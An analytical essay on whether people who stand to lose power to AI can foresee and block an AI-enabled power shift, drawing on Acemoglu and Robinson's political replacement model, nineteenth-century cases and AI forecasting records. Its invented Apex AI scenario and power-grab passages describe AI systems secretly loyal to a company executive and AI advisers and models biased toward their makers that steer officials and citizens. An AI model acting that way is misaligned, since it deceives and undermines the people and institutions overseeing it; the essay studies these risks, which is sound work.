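# Can Those Who Stand to Lose Power to AI See It Coming and Stop It?

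## Who stands to lose from AI, and the argument that they will stop it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change who holds power, both inside countries and between them. Governments, armies and large companies depend on the work of many people, who can refuse, strike, resign or vote. If AI systems come to do most of that work, whoever controls the best systems will need far less cooperation from anyone else. An *AI-enabled power shift* is a large change in who controls political, economic or military decisions, caused by unequal control of advanced AI. The *rising actor* is the person, company, faction or state that gains power from the shift. A *threatened actor* is anyone who would lose the political or economic position they hold now.

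On that definition, most of the people who run things today are threatened actors. Many observers find this reassuring because they are sure that people with so much to lose will see the shift coming and stop it. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims and on exactly what each group has to lose.

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. It calls a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A parliament, a general staff or a rival company can lose its position in a much less severe power shift.

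### Three routes to a shift in power

*Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, is one of the few general accounts of the danger. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published it in April 2025, and Hadshar updated it that December. She works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Technology has shifted power before. Printing presses helped move it from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. Hadshar expects AI to differ because it could automate many kinds of work at once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. The leaders of such undertakings have to persuade those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable, but they would not have to persuade an AI workforce. All this depends on further progress in AI. In a December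 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI stopped at its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a historically familiar kind.

She describes three routes, which can combine. In a *power grab*, somebody uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might deploy military systems that obey him personally instead of the law. A company executive might build secret loyalty to himself into systems that appear to work normally, then sell them to the government. An attacker might hack many military systems at once.

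*Economic forces* can take power from citizens without anyone seizing it. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who produce things and pay taxes. If AI companies came to supply nearly all public revenue, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that depend on oil. Norway is the usual counterexample, an oil producer with a healthy democracy. Hadshar said its older institutions may explain this, but she also noted that oil supplies roughly 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states. She expects AI's eventual share to be higher than either.

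*Epistemic interference* is the erosion, deliberate or not, of people's ability to understand events and coordinate on them. Possible causes are secrecy, the speed of change, AI advisers biased towards their makers, and lobbying that AI tailors to each politician. This is the least studied of the routes. In *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post announcing her article, Hadshar wrote that she had found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice, although she thought it might have an early point of no return.

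Her account is not a consensus view, according to the same post. Some researchers mainly fear the head of an AI company, and others a head of state. A third group worries less about ambitious people than about *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on.

### Apex AI and Project Fortress

Hadshar's profile includes an invented case in which the routes combine. In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. AI then improves AI in a fast feedback loop, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Competitors, including some in China, begin their own within months. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it consolidates all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a classified Oversight Council of officials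 and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems under one firm. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger get a persuasive case for it from models that Apex or Paradox built. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The two companies' executives could now take over the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and determine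 what the other members see.

The case is stylised, as Hadshar says, and is not evidence that events will go this way, but it helps show who loses what. Nobody in it stages a coup, and the one serious attempt to stop Apex fails because the president has to rely on Apex's own systems to judge it.

### What each threatened actor would lose

Few of the losers in such a story lose all their power. The sociologist Michael Mann divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its main title with Hadshar's profile, applies his scheme to AI. One kind of power can be converted into another, but the kinds are surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. So an actor can gain one kind of power while losing another, and may not regard the result as a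 loss.

Rival states stand to lose economic weight and, with it, the ability to resist, even if nobody attacks them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is a speculative essay on whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without breaking any international norm. A toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how a lead could widen. Suppose the size of an economy follows $E(t) = e^{t^n}$, and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B on this curve. If $n = 1$, growth is exponential and A stays about 2.7 times as large as B. If $n = 2$, the ratio between them is $e^{2t+1}$, which is about 20 when $t = 1$ and about 1,100 when $t = 3$. The ratio grows without limit even though B follows the same path as A. Whether AI would produce this kind of growth is an open question.

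The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws a comparison with the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration's work towards American AI dominance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, includes the judgement that the global south is "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the north. Even the leading state stands to lose as well as gain. In the Apex story, the US government outgrows China but loses control of its own decisions to a company.

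Legislators, officials and military officers hold power partly because others need their cooperation. A soldier can refuse an order and a civil servant can work slowly. According to *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on how a small group might seize power, even dictators rely on such people today. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about the ruling coalition around a head of state, which includes the intelligence services and can remove him. They also apply it to the board and senior executives around a company's chief. Loyal AI systems would take away this source of power. Yet each of these people might also gain from AI. A member of Congress could receive money and superhuman help with re-election in return for a vote. The coup report lists military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so a general could either lose power to AI or use it to gain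 power.

AI companies behind the leader risk falling so far behind that they can never catch up. The expert study lists ways incumbents can squeeze newer laboratories well before then: control of computing power and distribution, exclusive supply, bundling, capture of technical standards and intellectual-property suits. In the story, Paradox AI escapes by merging with Apex. Companies outside the industry are also at risk. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which the AI sector absorbs much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and can harm firms it disfavours by denying them access to critical applications.

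Owners of other wealth are perhaps the most ambiguous case. Hadshar suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that returns to capital might become so large that anyone who owns some grows very rich by present standards. Yet their children could end up with no political rights and no way to regain them. A landowner or investor who thinks mostly about money might still welcome the change.

Workers would lose the value of their labour, and strikes would then have no force. Hadshar regards labour as the main source of ordinary people's leverage because nobody can take it from them. Some workers might be affected later than others. Manual work is hard to automate, so manual workers' wages could rise for a time while office workers lose jobs. Professions such as law and medicine have licensing rules, which they will defend vigorously. Voters might keep their elections but lose most of their influence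 over what governments do. They could still receive generous state payments, and Hadshar imagines many of them content with that.

### What counts as blocking

*Blocking* means preventing, delaying or limiting the shift, or forcing the rising actor to share control. The clearest example is a ban on building certain systems. The president's attempt to stop the merger is narrower, since Apex would have kept its lead and its council seats even if it had succeeded. Limits can also apply to the systems themselves. Hadshar's profile lists training AI to follow the law and auditing models for secret loyalties.

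Shared control leaves the technology in place and spreads access to it. Congress and independent auditors could receive the most capable models when wide release is unsafe, and developers could build datacentres in democracies outside the United States. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, than about a single international AI project. In their version, an international body would contract with several competing developers. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections help others know when to act, though they do not block anything on their own.

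Stopping one actor from gaining power may help another gain it. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but the 80,000 Hours profile warns that it could make it easier for government officials to do so. Stopping any actor therefore succeeds only if it keeps power spread out.

The value of a delay is harder to judge. RAND, the American research organisation, sets out two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On one view, rivals erode the lead by investing and imitating. A delay might then be enough, because it holds the leader back while the others catch up. On the other view, a leader could entrench itself permanently, and a few years' delay would achieve little unless threatened actors used the time to obtain something lasting. Hadshar sees one opportunity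 to do so in the period when manual workers may have more leverage than usual and could press for stronger institutions.

### The argument in five premises

The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Threatened actors will see the shift coming, early enough to act.
2. They will recognise themselves as losers and want to stop it.
3. They will act together.
4. The rising actor will not win them over one by one.
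5. They will still have the means to stop it when they try.

The first two premises are distinct because a person can expect an upheaval without expecting it to affect him. In a 2023 Pew Research Center report that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected an impact on their own job. The third premise can fail because of a *collective action problem*, in which a group would gain from acting together but each member gains more by leaving the effort to others. The fourth concerns the choice between what scholars of international politics call *balancing*, joining others against a rising actor, and *bandwagoning*, joining the rising actor. An offer to share the gains may also face a *commitment problem*, in which one side will later have the power and the incentive to break the deal, and the other side knows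 it.

Several points support the case for all five. Hadshar is worried about the outcome, but she says preventing it is "in almost everyone's interests", including those of most of today's powerful people, who would lose out if a small group gained control of the important decisions. She expects them to "fight tooth and nail to retain their power". In the interview, Qureshi added the general public, staff at AI companies that are unsure of winning, and old institutions whose purpose is to preserve democracy. These groups already have the courts, the public budgets, the armies and most of the world's wealth, while a company like Apex begins with a product and needs electricity, chips and customers. Mature democracies almost never have coups. Rulers have also sometimes blocked a new technology because they feared it would make them easier to remove, which economists call the *political replacement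 effect*.

But the argument works as an account of collective blocking only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. The 80% is arbitrary, but the example shows that the premises may well not all hold even if each one is likely.

A single strong actor may need fewer of these premises to hold. A president with a legal veto, or a rival state with a capable army, can act without partners, so the third premise drops out and the fourth only concerns whether the rising actor can win over that one opponent. If each remaining premise has the same 80% chance of holding, one such actor would block the shift 41% of the time, and at least one of three would do so 79% of the time if their chances were independent. Their chances probably would not be independent. In the Apex story, for example,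 the president, Congress and the press all depend on advice from the same few systems, and one misleading forecast can keep all of them from acting. The chance of blocking the shift therefore depends a good deal on whether there are several opponents who can each act alone and who do not share the same blind spots.

Hadshar gives two main reasons for doubt. The change may come too fast for institutions that evolved at human speed, and people may be too confused to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary corruption. In the interview, she also worried that war, unemployment or a dispute over the rights of AI systems may distract people, that the rising actor may have enough money to buy off potential opponents, and that elections may continue while important decisions move elsewhere.

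## Why rulers block some technologies and promote others

Railways were a key technology of the Industrial Revolution, and some rulers tried to keep them out. By 1850 Americans had laid about 14,500 km of track, the British about 9,800 km and the Germans about 5,900 km. The Habsburg Empire had less than 1,400 km, and the Russian Empire only about 500 km. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson (2000) used these figures to ask why some societies turn down the best technology available. Their answer bears on the second premise of the optimistic argument, that threatened actors will want to stop an AI-enabled power shift. On their account, some people with a great deal to lose have no reason to resist, and a ruler who looks safe may resist hard.

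### Losing income and losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two groups that may oppose a new technology. *Economic losers* are people whose livelihoods it threatens. Their main example is the Luddites, skilled weavers whom mechanisation threw out of work. The Luddites fought the machines and failed, as did many similar groups of artisans. *Political losers* are people whose hold on government the technology weakens. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that only political losers block technology effectively. Economic losers without political power cannot stop it, and those who have power and expect to keep it can do better by allowing the technology and taxing whoever profits from it.

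They illustrate this with a monopolist who also controls the government. A rival has a better technology, which the monopolist can keep out at a cost $C$. If he blocks it, he keeps his profits $\Pi$ and stays in power with probability $q$. If he admits it, he loses those profits and stays in power with probability $s$, which is no higher than $q$. While in power he collects $T$ from the citizens and, if he has admitted the rival, a further $T^*$ in tax on the rival's sales. He blocks when

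$$(q-s)T + \Pi - sT^* > C.$$

If the ruler's power is not at stake, $q$ and $s$ both equal 1. The first term disappears, and he compares only his old profits with the new tax revenue. If the rival's technology is sufficiently better, the tax revenue exceeds those profits and he never blocks it, even though it ruins his own business.

A ruler who would lose power because of a new technology cannot rely on a bargain to compensate him. The gains from the technology could pay for a generous pension, but once he has given up power, he cannot make his successors keep paying it. This commitment problem leads him to refuse a change that could in principle leave everyone better off, even though economists often expect people to agree on any change that increases the total benefit.

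The tax argument holds only if governments can collect the tax. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that this ability may be limited, but they think a group strong enough to block a technology could usually get a share of the proceeds. Their reply is weakest when the profits go abroad, because a government whose companies lose business to a foreign AI developer may be unable to tax that developer. Economic loss alone could then give the government a motive to block the technology.

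Office workers who lose their jobs to AI resemble the Luddites, but unlike the Luddites, they can vote. Legislators, officials and army officers are closer to political losers, because their influence comes from cooperation that AI could replace.

### The ruler's choice, step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, built a fuller model around a single ruler. The other players are the citizens, who produce all the output, and an endless supply of possible new rulers. The ruler gets his income from taxes and receives nothing once somebody replaces him. Adopting a new technology costs nothing and multiplies output by $\alpha > 1$. "Technology" here includes laws and institutions that raise output, such as secure property rights. Each period runs as follows.

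1. The period begins with the existing technology.
2. The ruler adopts the new technology or refuses it.
3. Everyone learns how costly it would be to replace him.
4. The citizens keep him or replace him.
5. If they replace him, the new ruler decides whether to adopt.
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax.

The cost in step 3 is partly random, so the ruler has to choose before he knows how safe he will be. The cost can be negative, for instance when he is so incompetent that removing him is an improvement in itself.

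We can solve the model by working backwards from the choice of a new ruler, who always adopts the technology because he has already won power and can only gain from higher output. The citizens therefore know that they will get the technology if they replace the current ruler. If the current ruler has already adopted it, they replace him only when the cost of doing so is below zero. If he has refused it, they replace him whenever the cost is below $\alpha - 1$, the proportional gain in output, so refusing gives them an extra reason to remove him.

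So refusing a technology can only benefit a ruler if adopting it would weaken him in some other way. Adoption may enrich a competing class, as factories enriched the bourgeoisie. It may also cause unrest in places he does not expect. A ruler with twelve regiments and twelve provinces can station four regiments in each of three provinces he knows to be restless. If new industry could make any province restless, he has to spread his army out, one regiment to each. Or he may have survived because he suits present conditions, and he may not suit the new ones. Acemoglu and Robinson say that without some effect of this kind, rulers in their model would never block a technology.

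The table gives an example with invented numbers. Revenue is 100 without the technology and 120 with it, and a ruler who is replaced gets nothing.

| Ruler | Survival chance if he refuses | Survival chance if he adopts | Expected revenue if he refuses | Expected revenue if he adopts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 95% | 70% | 95 | 84 | Blocks |
| Entrenched | 95% | 95% | 95 | 114 | Adopts |
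| In open competition | 50% | 50% | 50 | 60 | Adopts |
| Insecure, and refusal invites conquest | 65% | 70% | 65 | 84 | Adopts |

Insecure and entrenched rulers are equally safe as long as nothing changes, but the entrenched ruler would keep more of that safety if the technology were adopted. A ruler in open competition has no special advantage to protect, so he has no reason to give up the extra revenue. In the full model, citizens are also likely to remove him if he refuses the technology, which gives him another reason to adopt it.

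Two numbers describe a ruler's position in the model. The first, $\mu$, measures his advantage over challengers after adoption, so a low $\mu$ means fierce competition. The second, $\gamma$, is at least 1 and measures how many times larger that advantage is if he refuses. His chance of survival is $\tfrac12 + \mu$ if he adopts and $\tfrac12 + \gamma\mu - (\alpha - 1)$ if he refuses, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Since adoption also multiplies his revenue by $\alpha$, he blocks when

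$$\tfrac12 + \gamma\mu - (\alpha - 1) > \alpha\left(\tfrac12 + \mu\right).$$

As long as neither chance has reached its limit, this rearranges to

$$\gamma > \alpha + \frac{3(\alpha - 1)}{2\mu}.$$

When $\mu$ is close to zero, the fraction becomes very large and the condition fails, so a ruler in fierce competition adopts. When $\mu$ reaches ½, the ruler is certain to survive adoption and gains nothing by refusing. A ruler can block only when $\mu$ is between these values. Suppose the technology raises output by 10% and $\gamma$ is 3. The ruler then blocks if $\mu$ is between about 0.08 and 0.41, where his chance of surviving adoption is between roughly 58% and 91%.

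Rulers also have less reason to block a technology when the gain from it is larger. If $\gamma$ is still 3 but the technology raises output by 50%, no ruler blocks it, whatever his $\mu$. In the simpler example, the insecure ruler accepts the technology once it would bring in more than about 136. This weakens the case for expecting rulers to block AI because it is so powerful, since a very productive technology also gives them more reason to take the risk.

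Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model by adding a rent, besides tax revenue, that the ruler receives only while in power and that does not grow with the technology, such as income from feudal estates. The higher this rent, the more likely he is to block the technology. Suppose office is worth another 500 to the insecure ruler in the example. He would then refuse even a technology that tripled his revenue to 300, because refusing gives him 95% of 600, or 570, and adopting gives him 70% of 800, or 560. How rulers would respond to AI therefore depends partly on how much they value ruling compared with revenue.

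A foreign threat makes a ruler less likely to block a technology, because blocking it could also lead to his removal. In the model, another country may invade, and it is more likely to succeed if the ruler's technology is behind. He would lose office in a conquest, just as he would in a revolt. When the threat is serious, the technology both raises his revenue and improves his odds against the invader, so $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha^2$ on the right-hand side of the blocking condition. In the case with a 10% gain, he then blocks only if $\mu$ is between about 0.11 and 0.33, a narrower range than without the threat. Competition between states over AI could also reduce blocking.

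Blocking also only delays technology in this model. Every new ruler adopts new technology on taking power, so technology still advances whenever a blocking ruler falls. In the version with rents, output in most cases eventually grows large enough that even established rulers stop blocking, although Acemoglu and Robinson note that this may take a very long time.

### Railways and factories in the nineteenth century

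Germany and Austria-Hungary began the nineteenth century with almost the same industrial output per head. On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany stood at 8 in 1800 and Austria-Hungary at 7. By 1913 Germany had reached 85 and Austria-Hungary 32. Britain went from 16 to 115 over the same period, the United States from 9 to 126 and Russia from 6 to 20. Acemoglu and Robinson think the attitudes of ruling elites explain part of this divergence.

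In Britain, a landowning aristocracy controlled politics, yet industrialisation went ahead. The aristocracy's position was secure, since the House of Lords protected its interests until after 1906. It also gave up power slowly, through three Reform Acts between 1832 and 1884, and many aristocrats had money in trade as well as land. They appear to be economic losers who kept their power and so had little reason to resist. But the case is weaker than it seems, because most landowners were not losing money during the several decades when resistance might have been most effective. Land rents rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s, as the same two scholars mention in their 2000 paper.

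Prussia is a better test because the same class changed its behaviour there. Before the revolutions of 1848, the Junkers, the landed nobility, opposed factories in the east of the country because they feared that factory workers would spread socialism. The state was suspicious of railways and favoured only industry with military uses. From the 1850s, the nobility began to ally with the rising industrialists in a partnership known as the coalition of iron and rye. The nobility secured a strong position in the new political institutions and, after the 1870s, tariffs on farm products. Its opposition to industry faded. Greater security may explain the change, but Prussia's rulers were also watching Britain and France industrialise, so the cause is uncertain.

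The United States is the example of open competition. In a longer working-paper version of the same study, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) point out that between 50% and 80% of white men in the American colonies could vote just before independence, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain. The country had no European-style landed nobility, and the Constitution limited what anyone could extract from office. Politicians who wanted to win elections gave voters what they asked for, including tariffs for manufacturers and subsidies for railways.

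Russia and Austria-Hungary lay in the range where the model predicts blocking. Their monarchs faced few formal limits on their power but feared revolution. They also had more to lose than British landowners, because much of their land was still worked under serfdom or something close to it. The Russian finance minister turned down railway proposals because he thought trains encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the country got its first line only after he died in 1835.

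Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Tsar Alexander II concluded that technical backwardness left the country open to attack, so he built railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Earlier tsars had feared that industry would threaten their rule by bringing strikes and urban unrest. It brought both, and the revolution of 1905 followed.

The Tokugawa shogunate, a government that depended on a coalition of great landowners, had almost closed Japan to foreign trade. Then Britain beat China in the Opium War in 1842, and an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan's leaders began to industrialise in self-defence, without first suffering a defeat, and a new government took over in the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

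That government also decided who would benefit. It stripped power from the daimyo, regional lords with their own armies, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families who worked closely with officials. It adopted a constitution modeled on Prussia's, with an upper house largely reserved for the ruling elite. Japan's leaders had found an option between blocking a technology and letting it in freely. In the worked example, the insecure ruler need only raise his chance of surviving adoption from 70% to 80% to make adoption the better choice, since 80% of 120 is 96. A government that brings private AI developers under a state project, as in the Apex story, is attempting something similar.

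### Who does the blocking, and the Ottoman printing press

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Ottoman sultans were much less secure than they seemed, and that rivals deposed and beheaded many of them. Judges, great landholders and the janissaries, an elite military corps, could all threaten a sultan who displeased them. This insecurity would reconcile the empire's stagnation with the model, in which entrenched rulers adopt new technologies. An old and popular explanation instead blames the stagnation on elites who were too entrenched for anything to change.

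Sultan Selim III wanted a stronger army to face enemies such as Russia, and in 1792 and 1793 he issued regulations for military and fiscal reform. Established groups of powerful subordinates expected to lose by the reforms, so they joined forces and deposed him in 1807 with a religious ruling from the chief judge. A later sultan resumed the reforms in 1826, after further defeats, and succeeded partly because he could weaken the janissaries.

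Printing is a more disputed case. The Ottomans adopted new weapons quickly but took almost three centuries to approve printing in Ottoman Turkish. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) argues that sultans relied on religious authorities for legitimacy, and that those authorities owed much of their standing to their control over how knowledge was passed on. Cheap books would have weakened them, and without their support the sultan would have found it harder to govern and tax. European rulers already depended less on the church when the press arrived, so they had less reason to restrict it. On this account, the sultans allowed printing in the eighteenth century because they had by then found other sources of legitimacy.

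Other historians doubt that Ottoman rulers did much to block printing. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), questions the evidence for the early bans that many accounts take for granted. Few people in the empire could read, and scribes already supplied manuscripts to those who could, so weak demand, rather than a ban, may account for some of the delay. It is easier to accept that the sultans adopted weapons more readily than print. Like the Prussian state before 1848, they were readiest to adopt technologies that made them stronger.

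### How good the evidence is

Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings "necessarily speculative", with good reason. Nobody has measured $\mu$ for Tsar Nicholas I or for the British aristocracy. Scholars judge how secure a ruling class felt when they already know whether it blocked industry, so it is tempting to fit the judgement to the outcome. Almost any case can then be made to agree with the theory. In the Ottoman case, for example, a regime that seemed entrenched is said to have been insecure. Acemoglu and Robinson also treat Russia's defeat in the Crimean War both as an outside threat and as a blow to the tsar's position at home. These are separate explanations, and either could account for the change of policy.

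A statistical study avoids some of these problems. In *Testing the political replacement effect*, Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012) examined how the extent of market-oriented economic reform varied with the level of political competition in 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. If the theory is right, reform should be most extensive where competition is very strong or very weak, and least extensive in between. They found a pattern of this kind and concluded that their results "strongly support the theory".

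This is the best direct evidence for the pattern, though it concerns economic reform, not decisions to admit or ban a particular technology. It also cannot show what the governments in the middle feared. Other things that tend to accompany partial competition, such as weak administration, might hold back reform too. Dolfin, Knopoff and colleagues (2016), in *Escaping the trap of 'blocking'*, obtained a similar curve by simulating random interactions within a society. This suggests that the curve does not depend on one particular set of equations, but it adds no evidence about real rulers.

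### A ruler who expects to control the AI

The argument so far assumes that new technology makes a ruler easier to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson make this assumption by requiring $\gamma$ to be at least 1, and it is reasonable for factories and railways. The tsar could use a railway to move troops, but not to find out which of his officers were disloyal or to do their jobs if they resigned.

AI might both threaten rulers' power and strengthen it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says one reason for states to adopt AI is that AI systems, if the government succeeds in controlling them, don't build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. It adds that better surveillance makes AI especially attractive to states that put stability first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup. This would protect a dictator from his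 generals just as well as it would protect a democracy from a power grab.

Suppose the insecure ruler has a 70% chance of survival without AI and a 95% chance with it. His expected revenue is 70 without AI and 114 with it, so he adopts. He would adopt even if AI reduced his revenue from 100 to 74. In the original model the insecure ruler blocked the technology, but here he has the most reason to adopt it, because he has the most safety to gain. A ruler who was already certain to survive would gain only the extra revenue.

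AI could also change how citizens decide in step 4. In the original model, citizens know what is good for them and replace the ruler whenever they would be better off doing so. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and can pay to shift public opinion. As persuasion becomes cheaper, a single elite moves the public towards an even split so that it can cheaply assemble a new majority whenever it needs one. When two elites compete, the one with the majority may prefer to build a consensus that shuts the other out. In both cases, elites partly shape the wishes of the public that is supposed to hold them to account. The paper is theoretical and doesn't establish how far AI can move opinion in practice.

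In the 2006 model, society gains from adoption because output rises and bad rulers become easier to remove. If AI makes the ruler harder to remove, the second gain becomes a loss. Blocking AI might then be good for most citizens, but the ruler would have no wish to do it.

All this requires the ruler to control the AI himself. If a company controls it, the ruler is like the tsar, facing a technology that enriches a competitor, and the replacement effect gives him a reason to resist. The president in the Apex story had that reason when he tried to stop the merger. A head of government might therefore oppose a private AI company while promoting AI for his own use, and the simplest way to do both would be to take over the company. People who count on the state to restrain AI companies therefore need to know whether it is trying to restrain them or to gain AI for its own use.

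Rulers also share power with others in the state, and AI may make a president safer by making his generals, civil servants and legislators less necessary to him. They would then be the political losers, as the janissaries were, and any blocking would have to come from them. It is uncertain whether they would succeed. The janissaries removed one reforming sultan but lost to another less than twenty years later.

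Finally, the ruler in the model knows his odds of survival. A tsar deciding about railways could look at how industry had changed politics in Britain and France, and could wait a decade to see more, but a government deciding about advanced AI has no earlier country to study. If the insecure ruler in the table wrongly believes that AI will leave his chance of survival at 95%, he adopts it expecting 114. The true figure is 84, which is less than he would get by refusing. A ruler with both the motive and the means to block AI can therefore still let it in because he misjudges how it will affect him.

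## Whether a shift in power can be seen in time

A threatened actor needs to find out three things about an advanced AI system: what it can do, who controls it, and how that control will affect the actor's own position. The actor can learn one of these without learning the others. A defence ministry might test a system thoroughly and learn how well it plans operations, without discovering that the system is secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it. Outsiders may know who runs a company without having seen its newest model. The Oversight Council in the Apex story knows whose AI it relies on, but not how much influence it has lost as a result.

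The first premise of the optimistic argument holds only if somebody with the power to act learns all three things while there is still time. There is a lot of evidence about whether people can see what AI can do, but much less about the other two.

### Measuring the most capable models

Most outsiders judge AI by the models they can use, but companies may have better ones. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, companies already use some models without releasing them. Access to the best models could become very limited if models grow more dangerous or competition weakens. Some of this secrecy may be innocent, because a full account of what a model can do might leak sensitive information.

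Even released models are becoming hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a chart from a research organisation that tests AI. It gives each model a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, which may be several times longer than the model takes. METR pays experts to do the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

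$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A model's horizon is easy to estimate if the model fails many of the tasks, but if it succeeds at nearly all of them, very different horizons can fit the same results. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 16 hours if $\beta$ is 2 and 32 hours if $\beta$ is 1. Only longer tasks could distinguish between these estimates, and they are scarce. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

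The human times are uncertain too. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. The true horizon of a model reported at ten hours could therefore be anywhere from four to ten hours. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Officials therefore can't tell from the chart when AI will be able to do their own jobs.

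The chart also does not cover every model. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, needs at least a week or two for each evaluation, and skips some releases. Readers can still see the trend. The chart puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and nine months later its scale did not go high enough to measure the newest models.

### How well experts have forecast AI

In 2022, 169 subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. Three were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.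 On these four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single miss would be. But progress in the same kind of model probably caused all four misses, so they were not independent.

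A newer survey found the same tendency. In late 2025 the institute asked another panel how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment on the post. Earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three. A quarter of the superforecasters had also expected rapid progress, predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

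Threatened actors may not need experts to foresee a rise in capability. Across the 38 questions from 2022, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. But some of the questions were easy for the formula because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A government also couldn't correct for the experts' errors by assuming that they always underrate new technology, because the same experts were far too hopeful about green hydrogen. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

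People's accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-term risk, so track records give a minister little help in deciding whether to believe an alarmed adviser or a calm one.

People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

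| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
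| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most of the tests, though some had the advantage of answering after a new OpenAI model had already raised the mathematics score to 24%. They were worse at predicting the effects of AI progress, underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting far more public concern than there was.

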